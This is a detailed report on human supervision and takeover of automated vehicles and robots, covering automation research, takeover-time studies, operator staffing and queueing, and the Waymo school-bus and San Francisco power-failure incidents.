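If automation weakens awareness and skill, people should recover less well from a failure when the automation was doing more of the work. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is low for software that filters information, higher for software that recommends an action, and higher still for software that also carries out the action. For each outcome, they calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (the outcome consistently falls as automation increases) to +1 (it consistently rises).

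| Outcome | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

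The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments that crossed the boundary from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action, where the correlation with recovery (tau) was −0.90. This supports Endsley and Kiris's idea that people understand a situation better when they have to make the decisions. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure recovery. Tau also captures only the order of the results, so a value of −1 could mean that operators took half a second longer to recover or that they crashed.

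Another weakness is that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. In those four, which involved military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, they found hardly any sign of the predicted losses. They argued that the pattern might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems should not rely on it.

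These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The meta-analysis gave conditions the same rank unless their difference was statistically significant, so an experiment too small to detect a difference counted as having found none. One of the four experiments had only six participants, and another had three per condition. In the study of air traffic controllers, 20 professionals tended to do better without an automated aid than with an unreliable one, but the difference was not significant, so the meta-analysis counted it as zero.

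Jamieson and Skraaning also had evidence of their own. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and they handled failures about equally well in every condition.

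*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a slide deck by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), describes other studies with similar results. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events. They classified operators as in the loop in 127 candidate episodes and probably out of it in 17. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness or on performance after a failure. However, most participants in the 2002 study were engineers working alone, not licensed crews.

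Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the experiment with licensed crews:

- The automation never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Software that helps people to manage faults may well improve how they manage them.
- The awareness test asked which plant parameters were important, not what their values were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
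- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- Eight crews may be too few to show a difference in how well they handled the failures.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and recovery.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had already answered part of the criticism in earlier slides. Experiments with similar methods in the same laboratory had found the effects they were looking for, and the awareness test had detected differences between scenarios, so neither the design nor the measure was simply too insensitive.

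For takeovers, the objection about the valve matters most. When a robot hands the driving to a human, the automation stops doing that task, which never happened to the nuclear crews. Their experiment is closer to remote assistance, in which the software keeps working while the human deals with a problem in the world. The crews also worked in teams through a checklist, whereas a remote driver usually works alone from video. Every scenario included a stuck valve, so the crews were very unlikely to be surprised by the second or third. The nuclear results are therefore a good reason to doubt that more automation always reduces awareness, but they are weak evidence about an operator who suddenly has to steer.

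The experiments with students cannot show how much awareness a trained remote operator would lose. Passive watching probably reduces awareness somewhat, because the effect appears in several kinds of task and has a plausible mechanism, but how much this adds to the risk of a takeover is unknown.

### Countermeasures during monitoring

One remedy is to give operators regular spells of manual control. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy, some participants took back an automated monitoring task for 10 minutes in the middle of a session. They then detected more of the automation's failures than participants who had left it on throughout. Adaptive automation goes further by changing the degree of automation in real time, for example when an operator is performing badly. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes it as a promising way to reduce complacency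 and the loss of awareness and skill.

With a real robot, each spell of manual control requires a takeover and a handback. In the earlier made-up fleet, one manual spell per hour would add 200,000 handovers and, at the same rate of one incident per 1,000 handovers, raise the total from 100 incidents to 300. Planned handovers on a quiet road should be much safer than that, but they would have to be at least several times safer before the manual spells could prevent more incidents than they caused. Operators can avoid the extra handovers by practising on a simulator between watches, but this maintains only their skill, not their awareness of what the robot is doing at that moment.

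Operators can also stay involved without taking the controls. Onnasch and colleagues recommend leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern. A remote assistant could choose among several paths before seeing which one the software prefers. Choosing a path demands more thought than approving one, but it also takes longer and makes the robot depend on human answers more often.

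Varied work can relieve monotony, but it can also cause complacency. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, participants became complacent only when they had other tasks. The kind of task probably matters. In the simulator study *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers had a conversation, did a memory task or had nothing extra to do before they had to take over. The tasks affected control of the car less than the type of hazard did. But an operator has to look away from one camera feed to watch a second, which a conversation doesn't require.

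People kept checking software that alternated between low and high reliability, so variation in the automation itself may help keep operators alert. No company would make a robot less reliable for this purpose, but it could insert simulated faults into the video feed. If the extra caution fades as quickly as it did in *Looks Fine to Me*, the faults would have to be frequent, and operators might then dismiss a real one as another test.

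Shorter watches have the most direct evidence behind them. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour at the clock with half an hour of rest, their detection rate held up. His result and the 40-minute driving experiments both suggest watches of well under an hour, and the lifeguard findings suggest that even half an hour may be too long for a demanding search. But shorter watches mean more changes of operator, and each new operator has to learn what the robot is doing and what the last one was worried about. If the change comes just as the robot gets into trouble, the new operator is rested but knows almost nothing about the scene. Overlapping the two operators for a few minutes would reduce that risk, but it means paying two people to watch one robot during that time.

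## How long it takes to regain awareness and control

An operator who takes over without knowing the scene has to respond to the request, work out what is happening and bring the robot under steady control. Researchers most often time the response, which is the quickest of the three steps and the easiest to record.

| Measure | Ends when the human | Results from the studies below |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Makes a first deliberate control input | 2.72 seconds on average in cars |
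| Time to awareness | Has an adequate picture of the scene | Often more than 7 seconds in cars and more than 17 at a remote display |
| Time to stable control | Steers and holds speed steadily | Up to 40 seconds |

All three periods start at the request, so they overlap. A driver might brake after 2 seconds, notice a motorcycle alongside after 8 and still be weaving slightly after 20.

### Takeover time in cars

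Most of the evidence comes from people sitting in cars with conditional automation, which drives by itself but can ask the driver to take over within seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. Some researchers stop measuring earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. That movement is closer to a reflex and takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones, so it reveals less about whether the driver has understood the situation.

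Liang and colleagues quote a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases, in which the studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Real danger may make people faster, but drivers testing a prototype are also more likely to be watching the road than study participants who have a video to watch.

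Takeover time also depends on the time budget, which runs from the request to the point where the automation can no longer cope. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. Drivers respond later when they have more time, so the average of 2.72 seconds partly reflects how much time experimenters gave them. Takeovers can also take longer when there is no immediate hazard. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for such cases.

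Distraction tends to slow the response, but the size of the delay depends on the task. Among young drivers in light traffic, a phone conversation raised the mean response time from 2.58 to 2.76 seconds, whereas heavy traffic without a conversation raised it to 3.52 seconds. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) covers 304 takeover attempts by 104 people. Multitasking lengthened their reaction times when the car demanded a takeover, while people with experience of changing control were less likely to react dangerously late.

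For safety, the slowest drivers matter more than the average one. In an experiment where young drivers were reading before the request to take over, the mean takeover time was 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times were normally distributed, about one driver in 40 would need more than 7.1 seconds. Real takeover times are skewed toward slower responses, so the proportion could well be higher.

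### Awareness and stable control come later

Many experimenters give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, more than twice the average takeover time. Gold and colleagues tested this interval in 2013 and found that drivers still had low situational awareness. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) cites studies of where drivers look, which suggest that people need more time after taking control to perceive every relevant object.

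Regaining steady control can take even longer. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on interfaces for remote drivers, cites a finding by Merat and colleagues that drivers could need up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car fully, even though the situation was not critical.

A very fast first input can be a bad sign. Drivers with little time tend to overreact, and one who brakes hard after one second has a short takeover time but may surprise the driver behind. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulator takeovers and found that speed and quality depended on partly different things. Drivers with better situational awareness responded sooner, while takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can do and what the task demands.

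Drivers therefore need extra time after their first input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed experiments in which the recommended time budgets left an average of 6.00 seconds after a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They then tested this margin in a simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). Fifty-seven drivers travelled at 100 km/h towards a crash in their lane and had to steer around it. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after their first conscious input.

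However, every request came 7 seconds before the crash site, so drivers with 5 to 6 seconds left had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. These quick responders may simply be better drivers. Researchers would have to vary the time budget at random to find out how much the remaining time itself helps.

### What distance changes

These numbers do not apply directly to remote operators, partly because the steps of a remote takeover usually come in a different order. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports the steps that experts described in interviews. The vehicle notifies the operator while it is still bringing itself to a safe stop, and the operator connects and assesses the situation before taking control. A driver in a moving car, by contrast, often has to act before understanding the situation.

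But the remote operator also starts with less information than a driver in the car. Graf points out that the driver knows what the vehicle was doing before the request for help and the reason for the request. Even someone who was texting knows roughly which road the car is on and felt it brake. A remote operator may have been helping a different vehicle in another city a moment earlier.

The display then limits what the operator can find out. Robotics researchers compare a single camera view to looking through a drinking straw, because anything beside or behind the robot is out of sight. More cameras widen the view, but the operator has to work out how the pictures fit together. Ordinary video is also flat, which makes it harder to judge whether a car will clear a parked SUV.

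A remote operator gets no sound, touch or motion cues unless the robot has equipment to reproduce them. A remote driver doesn't feel a wheel start to climb a kerb, and may not hear a horn. A gripper pressing hard against a jammed part can look exactly like one barely touching it. A newly connected operator cannot use these missing cues to correct a mistaken first impression.

Remote operators face latency, a delay that a driver in the car does not have. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. A dash marks a figure the office did not publish.

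| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | None supplied | None supplied |

Tesla's missing latency figure matters most because its staff may drive the cars remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

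To see how latency compares with human response time, suppose a car is moving at 10 mph, or 4.47 metres per second, when it sends a request. The request takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator, the operator responds after 2.72 seconds and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the car. Before the response takes effect, the car travels

4.47 × (0.25 + 2.72 + 0.25) ≈ 14 metres

and it then still has to brake. Only about 2 of the 14 metres come from latency. The example combines Tesla's speed limit for remote driving, Waymo's overseas latency and a takeover time from people sitting in cars, so it doesn't describe any company's actual operation. At 2 mph, Tesla's limit for starting a takeover, the distance would be about 3 metres.

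Latency matters more once the operator is steering, because it delays every correction. If the car drifts left, the operator sees the drift a quarter of a second late, and the correction takes another quarter of a second to reach the wheels. The effect appears on the screen later still, and an operator who does not wait to see it may correct again and overshoot. The time to stable control may therefore grow by far more than half a second.

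An interface can compensate for some of this by drawing the car's predicted position over the delayed video. Graf tested a new method of predicting that position in a simulated double lane change at 15 km/h, with a round-trip delay of 400 milliseconds. Its predictions were on average 7.3% closer to the true position than those of an earlier method. This modest gain in accuracy doesn't show how much better anyone would drive with the new method.

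### Experiments on remote takeovers

Graf also measured how long people take to feel ready for a remote takeover. Eighteen participants, none of whom had remotely controlled an automated vehicle, watched recorded drives in which an obstacle or a road closure had triggered a takeover request. They had no time limit and nothing else to do, and they pressed a takeover button once they thought they understood the scene. With only camera images, they took an average of 17 seconds (range 3 to 44). They then answered only 31% of the questions about the scene correctly.

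The participants evidently felt ready long before they could describe much of the scene in front of them. Like other memory tests of awareness, this one may understate what they knew. The participants also never had to drive, and people might look longer if they expected to be responsible for a real car. Even so, 17 seconds is about six times the average takeover time in cars, and a car moving at 10 mph would cover 76 metres in those 17 seconds.

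Levendovics and colleagues put people under much more pressure. Fifteen licensed drivers controlled a simulated car from the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. The console suits research on remote control because users see only what its screens show. While the car drove itself, participants kept their heads outside the console and typed text messages. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded and the car gave up control, 3 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian had stepped into the car's path in half the scenarios, and the alarm was false in the rest.

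Takeover time did not predict who crashed. It averaged 2.82 seconds in runs with a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs without one, a difference easily explained by chance. Awareness, which the researchers scored from questions after each run, predicted collisions somewhat better. Across all runs the link was not statistically significant, but in the last two of the four scenarios, participants with higher scores had clearly fewer collisions (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55).

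These results fit the idea that understanding matters more than a fast first input, but they don't establish it. A collision could disrupt someone's memory of the scene, which would produce the same correlation. With only 15 participants, the two significant results out of four may not be repeated in a larger experiment. Most of the collisions were with the kerb, and participants had only one minute to practise with the unusual controls, so many may have crashed because they hadn't learned to steer the car. The study also modelled a handover to a driver inside the car, although its equipment resembled a remote operator's.

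Robots that work in one place give an operator more time. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, 2006) describes three robots that joined beams into a structure and could call a human for help. In one condition, the operator did another task with the screens off until a sound announced a request. In another, the operator watched the work throughout and could step in at any time. The jobs took roughly 7 to 8 minutes in both conditions, so the time operators spent catching up on the scene did not noticeably delay the work.

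Success rates were generally higher when the operator had been watching before taking over. Poor awareness among operators who had not been watching is one possible reason. Another is that the robots could call for help only with failures they detected, while an operator who was watching could also catch failures that the robot missed. Only two people took part, both members of the project. The researchers had given up on using novices, who were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. Even a good display will not make up for a lack of training in the first seconds after a takeover.

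### Interface aids for orientation

A replay of the last few seconds gives remote operators some of the history that a driver in the car would already know. *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006) tested replays of different lengths with different combinations of displays, using the same kind of assembly work. Operators understood the situation fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of video from one camera, and most accurately with 10 seconds from three cameras, so a designer has to choose between speed and accuracy. The best lengths could be quite different on a road, because a cyclist may move 50 metres during a 10-second replay, while the beams in a workshop stay still.

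Showing people more information can slow them down. In Graf's experiment with the takeover button, participants also used an interface that added highlighted obstacles, a map, laser-scanner data and the predicted paths of other road users. Their score rose from 31% to 51%, but their average time also rose, from 17 to 35 seconds. They did not find the task any less demanding, and they complained that the map was too prominent and did not help.

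Some of the improvement may have come from looking for longer. In Graf's data, each additional 10 seconds was associated with a score about 5 percentage points higher, so the extra 18 seconds could account for 9 of the 20 points. By the same relationship, an operator would need nearly 50 seconds to reach 60%. These estimates are rough, because time explained only 19% of the variation in scores, and people who look for longer may also be more careful in other ways.

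Highlighting the hazard appears more promising because it shows the operator where to look first. In a second experiment, Graf placed warning symbols next to what the vehicle's software had failed to interpret, which was an unfamiliar construction site at a junction. Participants saw the scene for either 7 or 10 seconds, so any difference between those with and without symbols could not be due to longer viewing.

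| Viewing time | Correct answers without symbols | Correct answers with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 10% | 40% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 80% |

The differences are large, but each percentage comes from only four or five scores. Participants had to find what had caused the request, and the symbols may have revealed part of the answer. Because the viewing times were fixed, the experiment could not show that the symbols shorten takeovers, although Graf concludes that they do.

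A stated reason for the request, such as "lane blocked by a stopped van", would give the operator similar help in words. Graf's symbols are the closest test of this among these experiments, because they show which object caused the problem, though not what the vehicle had planned to do. The da Vinci study by Levendovics and colleagues gives some sense of how much a reason could add. After an alarm with no explanation, between 20% and 40% of participants, depending on the scenario, failed to identify the cause of the emergency.

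But half of those alarms were false. If the software had explained them, it would have reported a pedestrian in danger who was safely on the pavement, and some drivers might have swerved for no reason. Highlighting has the same weakness, because the software can only mark problems it detects, and an operator who looks only at the marked object could miss an unmarked cyclist next to it. Graf cites a system that predicted a vehicle's failures up to 7 seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy, which still leaves room for many wrong or missing warnings.

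## Operators called in from a pool of many robots

An operator who watches one robot can lose awareness of it, but an operator on call for a fleet starts with none, because nobody watches a given robot until it sends a request. The request goes to a free operator, who then moves on to the next one, often from a different robot in a different city. McNamara wrote that at Waymo the exchange typically lasts only seconds before the agent returns to the pool.

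A steady flow of requests spares agents the long, empty watches that cause the vigilance decrement, and one agent can serve dozens of robots. But the agent starts each request without context and may not know, for instance, that the robot also had trouble at the last junction. Shift lengths differ between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's agents work for just under seven hours and take 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

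Thoughts about the previous robot can also distract an operator from the next one. Sophie Leroy, a management researcher, found in 2009 that people who left a task unfinished kept thinking about it and did worse at the following one. Operators in a pool resolve most requests, so this should matter mainly when they have to pass a difficult case to someone else.

A run of similar requests could be a bigger problem. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. By the same mechanism, an agent who has just seen 20 parked school buses with their lights off may overlook the lights on the next. The size of the effect could be quite different for trained agents looking at real streets.

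### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. A vehicle with an automated driving system then passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

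An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had driven past, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

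The order of events is well established, and so is the fact that the answer was wrong. The reason for the wrong answer is not. The NTSB has not reported what images the agent had, how long the agent looked at them, or how many requests the agent had already handled that morning. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far in its headline, because in September 2026 the NTSB still had not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against guessing the root cause before then. (Philip Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles.)

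The agent was in Novi, in the United States, which weakens two explanations that Markey's office raised. The agent was not one of the staff in the Philippines, who need only a local driving licence. The usual latency to Waymo's US centres is a fraction of a second, which explains little when the car is stationary and the stop arms stay out. A frozen or blurred image could still explain the mistake.

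Regulators have since found more cases but have not established a cause. The NTSB is examining another Waymo that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* school bus. In November, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 to correct its cars' behavior around school buses. NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it had identified came after that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which adds that Waymo reports no citations since March. The January case also came after the update. Faulty software, wrong answers from agents,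 or both could produce that pattern, and NHTSA is still reviewing the update and has not made a finding about it.

### What a narrow question leaves out

Waymo's prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent could not see any lights. The software treated the answer as permission to go, although an agent who merely couldn't see the lights would have had no reason to give permission.

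A short question also directs attention to one detail. An agent looking for flashing lights may not look for children at the kerb, whose presence would suggest that the lights were on. Other context can mislead the agent. Four cars had passed the bus before the agent answered, and if the agent saw any of them, he or she may have concluded that passing was legal. Nothing in the NTSB's account shows that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to ask about the scene as well as the lights.

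A safer prompt might state that the car has stopped for a possible school bus, show the seconds before the stop, and ask separately about the lights, the stop arms and any children. It would also offer "cannot tell" as an answer and keep the car waiting if the agent chose it. All of this would take longer. McNamara wrote that Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and that the average time from request to advice is a few seconds. An agent can answer a yes-or-no question that quickly because it requires little understanding of the scene, but this also makes a wrong answer more likely.

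Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a bus. If each agent was wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. Two agents looking at the same blurred image would both be wrong much more often, because their errors would not be independent. Waymo says it responds to mistakes by immediately decertifying the agent and then providing remedial training, which may improve the agent but does not change the question the agent has to answer.

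### Can the software reject a wrong answer?

The Austin case contradicts, at least for Waymo, the companies' assurance that their software ignores unsafe advice. But the software can check some kinds of advice much better than others.

If an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its own sensors detect and refuse it if it would hit a cyclist. McNamara's most specific promise is that the software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. If the agent instead supplies a fact the car requested, the car has much less to check it against, because it made the request when its own evidence was inconclusive.

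Suppose the software puts the probability that the bus's signals are active at 70%, and agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%

so software that trusts its agents would drive on. Even if it had started out 99% sure that the signals were active, the answer would reduce that to 50%. To overrule an agent, the software has to be very confident or has to treat some mistakes as so serious that even a 2% chance is too high. A car that required near-certainty before passing a bus would sometimes stay put after a correct "No", which delays traffic but endangers nobody on the pavement.

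The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus so that a child's safety does not depend on anyone braking in time. That reason applies even though the car may have been able to avoid a collision throughout, and might well have braked if a child had stepped into the road.

One failure disproves the claim that the software always rejects unsafe advice, but it does not show how often the software fails. The companies have not published how many wrong suggestions their software rejected or accepted. They could measure this safely by feeding the software deliberately wrong answers in simulation and counting wrong facts and wrong paths separately.

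### How many robots one operator can serve

In 2003, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can look after. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. The number of robots that one operator can keep going is called the fan-out:

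fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

A robot that works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 21, because 20 other robots can keep working while the operator helps one. Jacob Crandall and colleagues later measured both durations in experiments by recording how a robot's performance declined while the operator was busy elsewhere and recovered once the operator returned.

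The formula assumes that the operator can switch instantly. If each switch costs a further time *S*, in which the operator works out where the new robot is and what it needs, and the robot waits in the meantime, the fan-out becomes

1 + NT / (IT + *S*)

Graf's participants had to understand an unfamiliar scene, so their average times of 17 seconds with camera images alone and 35 seconds with the more detailed interface are plausible values for *S*.

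| Switching cost | Fan-out with NT = 10 minutes and IT = 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| 17 seconds | 13.8 |
| 35 seconds | 10.2 |

Switching between robots can therefore halve the number that one operator can handle, even though each switch takes well under a minute. Trained operators probably orient themselves faster than Graf's novices, especially when the software has already narrowed down the question. But a manager who calculates staffing from interaction time alone will hire too few operators, who may then compensate by looking at each scene for less time.

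Waiting lowers the fan-out further. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested this in 2008 with people supervising simulated uncrewed aircraft. When they counted the time that aircraft spent waiting for attention, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%. Most of the loss came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed them. Even with highly automated aircraft, the predicted number fell by 36%. A pool that sends every request straight to a free agent should avoid much of this delay, provided that the robot detects its own problem and an agent is free.

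### When requests outnumber agents

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo does not publish its number of requests, so the following rates are made up. Suppose a request occupies an agent for one minute on average, including switching. The pool can then answer 70 requests a minute.

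| Requests per minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50 | About one request in 200 has to wait |
| 65 | More than four in ten wait, and the average delay is about 5 seconds |
| 150 | The backlog grows by 80 requests a minute |

The first two rows use a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length. Delays rise sharply between the second row and the third. At 65 requests a minute, agents are busy 93% of the time, but few drivers behind the cars would notice a delay. At 150, the backlog reaches 800 after ten minutes, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits more than 11 minutes for an agent.

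The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 50 a minute after those ten minutes, the pool has spare capacity for only 20 a minute, so clearing the 800 waiting requests takes another 40 minutes. At the higher rate, each car needs help every 20 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 20 cars per agent, so 70 agents can look after 1,400 cars. The pool cannot serve the other 1,600, however skilled its agents are.

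Real backlogs could be smaller or larger than this. A car that is already waiting may not send a second request, which would slow the growth. Waymo says that its software resolves most requests before an agent replies, and these would drop out of the queue. But Waymo's 70 agents include a specialist team for collisions and towing, and agents can take only the requests they are certified for. Far fewer than 70 people may therefore be able to handle a surge of one type of request.

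### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that the car waits for the answer in these cases. The length of the wait therefore depends on the queue for agents.

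The times below combine Waymo's account with the city's, which appears in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's cars encounter dark signals, at first without notable trouble |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo blocks on the way |
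| 5:28 p.m. | Staff call Waymo's hotline to have the car moved |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Staff call again, and Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In another case, a stopped Waymo held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city cautions that its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power failure.

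Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, so not all of them were cars waiting for an agent at a dark signal.

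Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and acknowledged that a spike in requests created a backlog. If 7,000 crossings had each produced one request, all in the three hours after 5 p.m., the rate would have been about 39 a minute. A pool of 70 idle agents, each taking one minute per request, could have handled that, but not if they were already answering 50 requests a minute from the rest of the fleet. Requests may also have come in shorter bursts or taken longer than a minute, and fewer agents may have been available that day. Waymo's account to the regulator doesn't resolve these uncertainties, but a surge of fewer than 150 requests a minute can overwhelm a pool that is already busy.

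The queueing formula assumes that cars get into difficulty independently, but in a power failure hundreds of them meet the same problem within minutes, just when other people need help too. Emergency dispatchers handled about 40% more calls than usual that day. They rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. These calls took more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

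Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, observed in a commentary for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard for an agent who sees one car at a time and answers its request without considering the car behind.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That description fits the late suspension, which came nearly an hour after requests began to climb. But the software was designed to make a car wait for confirmation, and this created more requests than the pool of operators could handle.

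More agents would help only if they arrived quickly. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing in March that the company can increase the supply of remote assistance. To meet 150 one-minute requests a minute, Waymo would have to more than double the pool, and every minute of delay would add 80 requests to the backlog. Reducing demand can be faster. Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. That stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get through the dark junctions, which may be why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

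Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. One person's decision can now replace hundreds of separate answers, but it can also misdirect hundreds of cars at once if it is wrong for a particular junction, such as one where police are directing traffic, as they did that Saturday.

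## How command passes from one controller to the other

Even an alert operator who understands the scene can lose control of the robot if the transfer of command goes wrong. The crash near Nogales involved several faults in the transfer, although the same pilot was flying before and after the switch.

### The crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B was patrolling the border in Arizona. The uncrewed aircraft has a 66-foot wingspan and can weigh up to 10,000 pounds. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the head of Customs and Border Protection, describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the aircraft's camera from the other.

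Both consoles had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console that flies | On the console that works the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
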